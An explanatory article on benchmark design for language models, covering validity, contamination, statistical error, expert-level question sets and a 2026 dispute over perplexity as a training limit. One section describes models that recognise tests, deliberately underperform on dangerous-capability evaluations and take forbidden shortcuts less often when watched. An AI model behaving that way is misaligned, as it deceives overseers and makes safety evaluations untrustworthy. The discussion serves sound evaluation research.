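# Design criteria for language model benchmarks: validity, resistance to contamination and reproducibility

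## What a benchmark is and the qualities asked of it

A language model benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, track progress over time and judge what a particular model can do. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for measuring heights. In AI the fixed point is a shared set of questions. If two models answer the same questions under the same rule, a difference in their scores should reflect a difference in ability. Whether it does depends on the questions, the answers that count as right, what the models saw in training and how the tester ran the test.

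Developers, buyers and regulators use benchmark scores to make decisions. Developers run benchmarks for quick feedback while building a model, then publish the results in launch announcements. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score well on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments from readers including procurement specialists and business decision-makers. Scores also affect safety decisions. According to *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that commit them to certain actions if a model does well on tests of dangerous skills. The European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks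 to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. An inflated score on a coding test may cost a buyer money, but a score that is too low on a test of dangerous skills can do more harm, because the developer may release the model without safeguards that its own framework would have required.

### One item from question to score

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is now a historical example, but it is simple enough that each step in building it is easy to see. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes how students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, many of them practice questions for real examinations. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Five per subject serve as worked examples, another 1,540 are for adjusting settings, and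 14,079 make up the test.

Evaluators call a single question an item. One item in the college chemistry set is about the lanthanides, a row of metals in the periodic table, and the task is to pick the false statement out of four. Options A to C cover the metals' usual oxidation state, the number of neighbours they bind in compounds, and their reaction with acid. Option D is that their atoms get larger from lanthanum to lutetium. They actually get smaller, so D is the correct entry in the answer key, the list of reference answers.

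The harness, which is the software that runs the test, builds a prompt. The prompt opens with the line "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about", followed by the subject. Up to five solved examples come next, then the lanthanide question with its options, and finally the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The harness compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice. The grader, here a simple program, compares that letter with the key and awards 1 or 0. The average over all items is the model's accuracy.

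The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the whole test and 26% on college chemistry, where random guessing would score 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. They used the 95th percentile of human candidates where an exam had published results, and made what they call an educated guess where it had not.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues distinguish a benchmark's content from its design. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the decision rule that matches outputs to the key, and the aggregation procedure that turns item scores into one number. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, plus the evidence that the scores track that ability. Even aggregation involves a choice. An average over all MMLU items gives more weight to subjects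 with more questions, while an average of the 57 subject scores weights them equally, so the same answers can produce two different overall scores.

Newer benchmarks follow the same sequence, but with more complicated steps. A model may reason at length before it answers, so the harness has to extract the final answer from a long text. The model may also have tools, such as a program for running code. When many answers would be acceptable, a second language model often does the grading, using a written marking scheme.

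### Five qualities and the failures they guard against

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score reflects the ability its makers say it measures. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) illustrates this with the question of whether solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad captures all the components of reasoning, and only those. A test can fail by leaving out part of the ability. The MMLU chemistry questions omit laboratory work and the planning of a synthesis, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model could do a chemist's job. A test can also fail because something irrelevant affects the score. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed one end-of-input marker from the prompts for UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, its accuracy dropped by several points even though the model itself had not changed.

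A benchmark's difficulty has to suit the models it tests. In 2020 MMLU was too hard for most models. Three versions of GPT-3, with between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, no better than guessing, so the test could not rank them. By mid-2024 the leading models had clustered around 88%, a state that evaluators call saturation. Makers of new benchmarks therefore aim for a high level of difficulty. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose as one criterion that questions and answers should be at or near the average level of human experts.

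The answer key must also be correct. If the MMLU key wrongly listed C for the lanthanide question, a model that answered correctly would lose the point and one that answered C would gain it. Such errors matter little for weak models, which make hundreds of genuine mistakes, but they may account for most of the apparent mistakes of a model that gets nearly everything right. The grader, whether a program or a model, needs checking as well, because it can misread answers even when the key is correct. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing automated marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

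Contamination is the exposure of a model to test items, their answers or close variants before or during the test. MMLU's questions came from the public web, as does much of the text on which developers train their models. A model trained on the lanthanide question can recall the letter D without using any chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-3. They reasoned that the text of memorised questions would be highly predictable to a model and that the model would also answer them well, so predictability and accuracy should rise together across subjects. Instead, the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without worked examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-3, but a handful of memorised items may not show up in subject averages, and the check does not cover models trained after MMLU itself went online.

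Reproducibility means that a second tester who repeats the evaluation gets the same result, within a stated error. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU when the prompts included five worked examples, but about 37.7% on the same questions with none. A tester who knew only the first score and left out the examples would get a result about six points lower without making a mistake. The result may also depend on the provider, because different companies may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible as well as valid.

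### Three arrangements

Benchmarks also differ in who may see the questions and who decides which answers are good. Guo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements.

In a white-box benchmark, anyone can read the items and the reference answers. Examples are MMLU, GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (a set of short programming tasks). "White-box" describes access to the test here, but other authors use it for access to the model. *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent* (2024), for example, uses it for evaluation that requires the model's token probabilities. The original MMLU procedure is white-box in both senses.

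A black-box benchmark keeps its items, its answers or both hidden from model developers. Its maintainers run the test themselves, or score the answers developers submit, and report the result. SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2019, returns only aggregate scores from a closed server. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a current government example, began in July 2026 and tests volunteers' models on unseen data inside a sealed-off environment, starting with image analysis. Guo and colleagues also count newly written question sets as black-box, such as GPQA, an expert-written question bank. The narrower definition, which requires hidden items or answers, is more useful because a new question set may be open for anyone to read.

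Crowdsourced judgement does not require an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, visitors supply both the items and the grading. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site combines the votes into a ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of the data it collects.

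### The error on a score

Suppose a benchmark has 400 chemistry questions, each marked right or wrong, and a model answers 280 correctly, for a score of 70%. On another 400 questions of the same kind, it might have answered 271 or 290 correctly, because some sets contain more questions it can answer than others. The standard error is the typical difference between the measured score and the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

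The calculation is short. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Let *p* be the model's accuracy on the pool. A single question then yields 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the variance of such a quantity is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

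$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows the true *p*, so the tester uses the measured score instead. For the chemistry benchmark, this gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, on each side of the score, from 65.5% to 74.5%. If testers drew many such sets of 400 questions and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool.

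The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many questions, such as 1,600 instead of 400. On MMLU's 14,079 test items, GPT-3's overall score of 43.9% has a standard error of 0.4 points. Some individual subjects may have as few as 100 items, and at that size a score of 26% has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too large to distinguish the score from guessing.

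The formula accounts only for sampling error. If leaked answers lift the chemistry score from 70% to 80%, the standard error falls to 2.0 points, and the contaminated result looks more precise than the uncontaminated one. The formula also does not account for wrong answer keys or badly chosen questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it gives an interval that is too wide, because the 400 questions are then fixed and the only remaining uncertainty is that a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Most people who quote a score want to know how well the model does at chemistry in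 general, so they need the wider interval and some reason to believe that the 400 questions are a fair sample of the chemistry they care about.

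## Deciding what the score is meant to show

A benchmark designer has to decide what counts as chemistry before judging whether 400 questions are a fair sample of it. The designer therefore defines the ability first, then splits it into parts, chooses tasks that need it and little else, samples those tasks so that they represent the ability, and finally writes down which claims the score will support.

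### Five steps for the 400 chemistry questions

The word "chemistry" could cover recalling the charge on an ion, planning a synthesis or noticing that a flask is about to boil over. A usable definition for a written test might be the ability to answer, with a calculator but no reference works, the questions a final-year chemistry student should manage on paper. This definition sets the level and the working conditions, but the designer should also list what it leaves out, such as laboratory skill and searching the literature.

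One way to split this ability is by field (organic, inorganic, physical and analytical chemistry) and by kind of work (recalling facts, calculating quantities, predicting products and interpreting data). Crossing the two gives 16 cells, with 25 questions in each. The number of questions in each part limits how finely the designer can report results. At 70% accuracy, the standard error grows from 2.3 points on the whole test to 4.6 on the 100 questions in one field and 9.2 on a single cell. A separate score for predicting inorganic products would have a margin of error of 18 points either way.

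A question about the mass of a precipitate requires chemistry, but also arithmetic, careful reading and an answer in the form the grader expects, and a model can lose the point on any of them. The calculator removes some of the arithmetic. To estimate how much the other demands affect the score, the designer can write a second version of each calculation question that supplies the chemical reasoning and leaves only the arithmetic. If a model misses 30 of the 100 original questions and 20 of the second versions, up to two-thirds of its errors on the originals may have nothing to do with chemistry. Multiple-choice questions can instead overstate a model's knowledge of chemistry, because it may reach the right option by ruling out implausible ones.

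Past exam papers are the easiest place to find 400 questions, but features of the original exams can distort the score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that candidates sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. The mix of topics also affects the score. Suppose a model answers 85% of organic questions correctly, 75% of inorganic, 65% of physical and 55% of analytical. With equal numbers of each, it scores 70%. If the exam papers are 60% organic, with the rest divided evenly, the same model scores 77%, a shift larger than the 4.5-point margin of error on the whole test. Drawing questions at random within each cell of the grid prevents this. Equal weights are still a choice, and a drug company might reasonably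 prefer more organic chemistry, which is a good reason to publish the four field scores alongside the total.

The last step is to state the claim a score would support. A score of 70% on this test would support a claim such as "the model answers about 70% of written, final-year chemistry questions of these kinds, with a calculator". A claim that the model can do a chemist's job would need other evidence, such as working chemists' ratings of its experimental plans. Writing the claim down before running any model makes it harder to pick a flattering interpretation afterwards.

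### What 445 published benchmarks did

Bean and colleagues studied how often designers take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those for relevance, leaving 522. On a sample of 50 papers, the model's choices scored 84% against human labels on F1, a measure that penalises both missed papers and wrong inclusions. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the 522 papers, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

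About 22% of the papers did not define what their benchmark measured. Among those that did, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so roughly six in ten benchmarks had a target that was either undefined or disputed. Convenience samples (whatever data were at hand) supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some of the items in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

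These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the most influential. From the results Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including its scope and its parts.
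2. Measure that phenomenon only, and check whether output formats or unrelated subtasks affect the score.
3. Build a representative dataset, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination with detection tests and a held-out set of items.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty of every main score.
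7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for want of the target ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining each link from definition to task, metric and claim.

Bean and colleagues then applied the list to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. It does well on several points, since its makers wrote the problems from scratch, had people check them and reported results over repeated runs. But the makers gave their own model a calculator without building one into the benchmark, so scores can differ with the tester's setup. They also did no error analysis. Models later did markedly worse on fresh problems of the same type, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that a claim about "logical reasoning" needs more argument.

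A checklist like this helps designers catch omissions, but it cannot establish validity. A designer could follow all eight recommendations and still produce a score that predicts nothing outside the test.

### Testing validity with data

Ryan Kearns, who co-wrote the review, tried to assess validity from the scores themselves in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The approach draws on an old idea from psychology. If two tests both measure chemistry, models that do well on one should do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. The two tests should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. If every test correlates equally with every other, the scores may reflect something real, but there is no basis for calling it chemistry.

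Psychologists check for these patterns with a latent factor model:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here *x* is the list of one model's benchmark scores and *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities. The weights in *L* set how strongly each ability affects each score, and *e* is the error specific to each test, for instance from confusing wording. The method suits people better than language models, because language models vary greatly in size and larger ones do better at almost everything. A latent factor model with no information about size may find one dominant "ability" that largely reflects size. Kearns suspects this happened in an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that explained 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results and named it "Artificial General Ability". The suspicion is plausible but unproven, because size explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor in their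 data.

Scaling laws predict performance from a model's size or the amount of computing used to train it. Kearns examined a version by Ruan and colleagues that compresses scores from several benchmarks into a few components, then uses those to predict results on new tasks. The compression treats every score as free of measurement error, so the quirks of a particular test become part of the estimated abilities.

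Kearns's structured capabilities model joins the two. In simplified form:

$$f = w\log n + \varepsilon, \qquad x = Lf + e$$

The number of parameters, *n*, now influences the abilities, and *w* sets how fast each ability grows with size. The term *ε* is the part of ability that size does not explain, and *e* is still the error of individual tests. Kearns also transformed the scores so that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing rate and levels off near 100%.

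Kearns used data on 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The data covered 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, reading logical formulas and tracking shuffled objects. In the standard latent factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. In the structured model, three sizeable factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps, which appears mostly in the largest models.

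Two statistical criteria that penalise complexity favoured including size. The evidence for the other claims is weaker. Kearns says that including size exposed the dominant factor as an illusion, but a model with the S-shaped curve and no information about size split the variance almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to be mostly responsible for that result. In a second experiment, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and predicted how the top fifth of models would do on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for size alone. It did better than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average gain came from a single subtask.

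The names of the three abilities are also interpretations, chosen after seeing which puzzles clustered together. A stricter test would state the clusters in advance. For the chemistry benchmark, that would mean predicting that its scores correlate more strongly with scores on other chemistry tests than with scores on a history quiz, even among models of the same size, and then checking.

### Rankings and absolute scores

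The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) sets out the critics' case. Critics argue that benchmarks narrow research goals and invite gaming, that researchers build models that exploit accidental patterns in the data, and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. They consider comparisons between people and machines especially misleading. These criticisms leave unexplained why the field made enormous progress by competing on benchmarks.

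Hardt's lecture *The emerging science of benchmarks* (2024) discusses the external validity of model rankings, meaning whether the order of models on one dataset holds on another. The best-known evidence is from 2019, when Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models barely changed, as Koyejo recounts in *Compass and certificate*. The old scores therefore greatly overstated the models' accuracy on new photographs but could still be used to pick the best one.

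A ranking stays correct when the distortion is about the same for every model, which is doubtful for language models. ImageNet competitors largely trained on the same pictures, but developers of language models train on huge collections of web text that outsiders cannot inspect. The book's summary, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, warns that differing exposure to similar tasks skews comparisons. Suppose model A would answer 70% of chemistry questions in an unfamiliar style and model B 74%. If practice on exam-style questions adds 10 points for A and 2 for B, they score 80% and 76% on the benchmark, and the order is wrong even though neither developer has cheated or seen the test. Hardt's own research with Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner is among the main evidence that this happens.

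Rankings deserve more trust than absolute scores, but mainly among models with similar training, such as successive versions from one laboratory. Some decisions also need an absolute score, because the best of the models tested may still be unsafe. Koyejo compares a benchmark used for research to a compass and one used for approval to a certificate. A developer who relies on a misleading research benchmark loses a training cycle, but if a regulator approves a system based on a misleading score, the public suffers the consequences.

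### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that has no questions in the usual sense. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for using perplexity to compare developers' models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually comes next at each of *N* positions, then

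$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

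Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's published curve shows how well models predict code held out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that models began resolving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a set milestone.

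The measure is attractive because private code is hard to leak and there is no answer key that could contain errors. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also points out that the loss has remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete. But the measure has a problem at the first design step, since Pachocki describes the target as general intelligence, while the task is predicting one company's code. That code is also a small convenience sample.

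Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards successful outputs. Developers can shift the number through their choice of training setup or evaluation format. A cap would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous route. The figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates from Kaplan's post bear out the first objection:

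| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have equal loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but comes third on capability, so loss does not rank these models correctly either. The index, Anthropic's version of the one described in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, places many benchmarks and models on a common scale, so it inherits any faults those benchmarks share. However, independent evidence also suggests that perplexity misses some differences in capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among open models with equal perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as at the leading edge, with a 95%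 interval of 35% to 75%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that perplexity does not even always favour the model that predicts more accurately, because a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct predictions.

Comparing laboratories is harder still because each measures loss on its own code and uses its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16 when the word is one token, but only 4 when it is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, expects this effect to make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect, and testing every model on the same text would remove the difference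 in code.

A cap on capability reverses the usual incentive for gaming a benchmark, because developers benefit from making their models look worse. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude, though subtler tricks might pass. They still support the proposal as a first standard that others could amend.

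Pachocki had conceded several of these points, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the omission of progress outside pretraining. How much the number shows is still disputed. It is good evidence that one laboratory's pretraining is improving, but it leaves out too much to be the only measure of what a finished model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the number hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which the models improved greatly. Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

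### When the model recognises the test

Every claim from a benchmark assumes that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises it is being tested can behave differently, even if it has never seen the items. Artificial names, tidy scenarios or an exam format may be enough for it to recognise a test. System cards that developers published with new models in 2026 describe signs of such recognition, and Pachocki expects models' awareness of evaluation to increase further as pretraining improves.

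How much it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on what the score is meant to show. With the 400 chemistry questions the effect is probably small, because a model trained to answer correctly has little reason to answer differently in an exam. With a test of dangerous skills, a model that had learned to avoid restrictions might fail on purpose, and its score would then be only a lower limit on its ability. Tests of conduct are the most vulnerable. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test items, the measured rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A successor that recognises 95% of them scores 1.45%, so it looks about twice as safe even though it behaves the same in real use.

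Testers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and report results separately for the items where they appear. This helps, but a model may recognise a test without making such a remark, and the items it recognises may differ in difficulty from the others. A better check is to run two matched versions of a task, one with the usual signs of a test and one built from records of ordinary use, and see whether the model's behaviour differs between them.

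## Setting questions near expert level

Suppose ten models take the 400-question chemistry test. All ten get the same 250 questions right and the same 110 wrong, so their ranking depends only on the remaining 40. Every model scores between 62.5% and 72.5%, but a reader can't tell from these totals how few questions separate the models. A test can sample chemistry fairly and still have this problem if most of its questions are too easy or too hard for the models taking it.

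### How much one item reveals

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, measures how much each question contributes. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that a test-taker passes an item:

$$P(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here *θ* is the ability of the model taking the test and *b* is the difficulty of the item, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the model passes half the time. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability.

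An item is useful if a small change in ability produces a large change in the pass rate compared with the noise in a single right-or-wrong answer. The slope of the curve is *aP*(1 − *P*), and the variance of one answer is *P*(1 − *P*). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the item's information:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

With *a* = 1, an item carries 0.25 units of information if a model passes it half the time, about 0.05 if it passes 5% or 95% of the time, and none if it passes never or always.

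Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. If the model has a 50% chance of answering each of the 400 chemistry questions correctly, the total is 100 and the standard error is 0.1. If the chance is 95%, the total is 19 and the standard error is 0.23. The designer would need about 2,100 questions at 95% to match the precision of 400 at 50%.

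Discrimination has an even larger effect, because the formula squares it. Doubling *a* quadruples the information of an item with an even chance of success. If vague wording keeps strong models from doing better than weak ones, *a* is close to zero and the item provides little information, whatever its pass rate. A wrong answer key can make *a* negative, because better models more often give the true answer and are marked wrong. Squaring removes the minus sign, so designers should check *a* as well as the information.

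Multiple-choice questions give less information about a model's ability because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. If a model that knows nothing still answers a four-option question correctly 25% of the time, the information at the point where the model's ability equals the question's difficulty falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

A benchmark's average score is a poor guide to the difficulty of its individual questions. A model could score 50% on 400 questions by having an even chance on each, or by always passing 200 and always failing the other 200. Designers therefore need to test a range of models and inspect the results for each question. They also need to set the difficulty above the level of the best current model, because the benchmark will mostly be used to compare later ones. Questions that every current model fails may help to distinguish those later models, provided that the reference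 answers are correct.

### GPQA: experts against skilled non-experts

To build GPQA in 2023, Rein and colleagues hired 61 contractors, who held PhDs or were studying for them, to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A second expert in the same field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the revised version. Three skilled non-experts, who had similar qualifications in a different field, then tried to answer it. They could search the web freely but could not ask a language model.

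The validating experts scored 65%, or 74% after Rein and colleagues discounted clear mistakes the experts later recognised. The non-experts scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. These scores are good evidence that the questions require specialised knowledge and that most have answers that other specialists accept. GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 39%.

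Most published GPQA scores use the Diamond subset, which has 198 questions, broadly those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Selecting questions this way inflates those experts' scores, so a fair human baseline requires new participants. OpenAI recruited some in 2024, and they scored about 70%.

By late 2025, models had passed that mark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the top five scores on Diamond as 87.7% for Grok 4, 85.4% for GPT-5, 84.4% for Gemini 2.5, 83.4% for Claude 4.5 and 82.9% for GLM 4.6. With 198 questions, the standard error on each score is about 2.5 points, so even the gap between first and fifth could be due to chance.

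### Humanity's Last Exam: questions that models fail

In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), Scale AI (a data company) and their contributors say they filtered questions against models instead of people because models already exceeded 90% on tests such as MMLU. Scale Labs describes a contest among nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.

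Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) submitted questions to a system that first tested them on several leading models. A short-answer question went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed, which two rounds of expert review reduced to a public set of 2,500. About 41% of these are mathematics and 7% chemistry, and roughly a quarter are multiple-choice.

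No model that the organisers tested at the launch in January 2025 reached 10%. The scores were low partly because the organisers had picked questions that some of those same models got wrong. This filtering also makes comparisons slightly unfair. If two models are equally able but make different mistakes, and the organisers filter with only one of them, that model will score lower because they kept the questions it got wrong.

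Scores nevertheless rose quickly. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that every reported score was still below 30% in June 2025. Figures from Akhtar and colleagues imply a top score of about 38% in late 2025. In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. By November Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%, Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. The eight-point gap between Fable and Astra is about four standard errors, so the subset still separates some of the strongest models, but the 0.9-point gap between Astra and Gemini could easily be due to chance. Scores on the subset are not comparable with those on the original 2,500 questions.

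### Why a filter for failure also collects mistakes

A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. A filter that keeps only failures favours both kinds. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 950 are sound and 50 have wrong keys, and suppose that models always fail the 50. The share of bad questions among the survivors then depends on how good the models are:

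| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong keys among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |

The contributors are equally careful in every row, but better models filter out more of the sound questions and leave in those with wrong answer keys. Filtering against models therefore becomes riskier as the models improve. Ambiguous questions also accumulate, because a model may give one defensible answer while the key lists another. Cash prizes for stumping models make this worse because they reward obscure wording as well as difficulty.

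The filter for Humanity's Last Exam passed about 19% of attempts (13,000 of 70,000), so it could have raised the share of bad questions by a factor of up to 5.4. For example, if 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those passed, they would have made up 16% of the candidates. These upper limits are rough, partly because some attempts may have been rewrites of the same question.

Expert review should remove many of these mistakes, and Phan and colleagues warn that stumping models does not make a question good. But they did not expect reviewers to check solutions that would take more than five minutes to verify. Many expert-level calculations take longer, so the review was weakest on the questions where mistakes were hardest to see. The 15.4% rate of expert disagreement with the published answers is about what one would expect from this process.

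GPQA's experts had to solve the questions themselves, which is much safer. Suppose a set has 950 sound questions and 50 with faulty keys, and each expert has a 65% chance of answering a sound question correctly and a 10% chance of picking the same wrong option as a faulty key. If two experts must both match the key, about 401 sound questions pass and, on average, 0.5 faulty ones. Real experts share some misconceptions, so more faulty questions would pass in practice. The method also discards more than half of the sound questions, especially the hardest, which keeps the test close to what the validators already know.

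Designers could combine the two methods by first removing the questions that models answer correctly, then asking experts to solve the rest without seeing the answer key. For Humanity's Last Exam, two expert solutions for each candidate question would have required 26,000 sessions, but the designers would have learned how many questions were truly difficult, rather than ambiguous or wrongly keyed.

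### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Even a benchmark that starts at the right difficulty becomes easier as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues measured how often benchmarks have stopped distinguishing between the best models as a result. They collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by major developers, published between January 2022 and November 2025, and added widely cited ones from the research literature. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring rules and up-to-date results, then added some to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. The final set had 60 benchmarks, between 1 and 114 months old. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, and a second person reviewed every entry.

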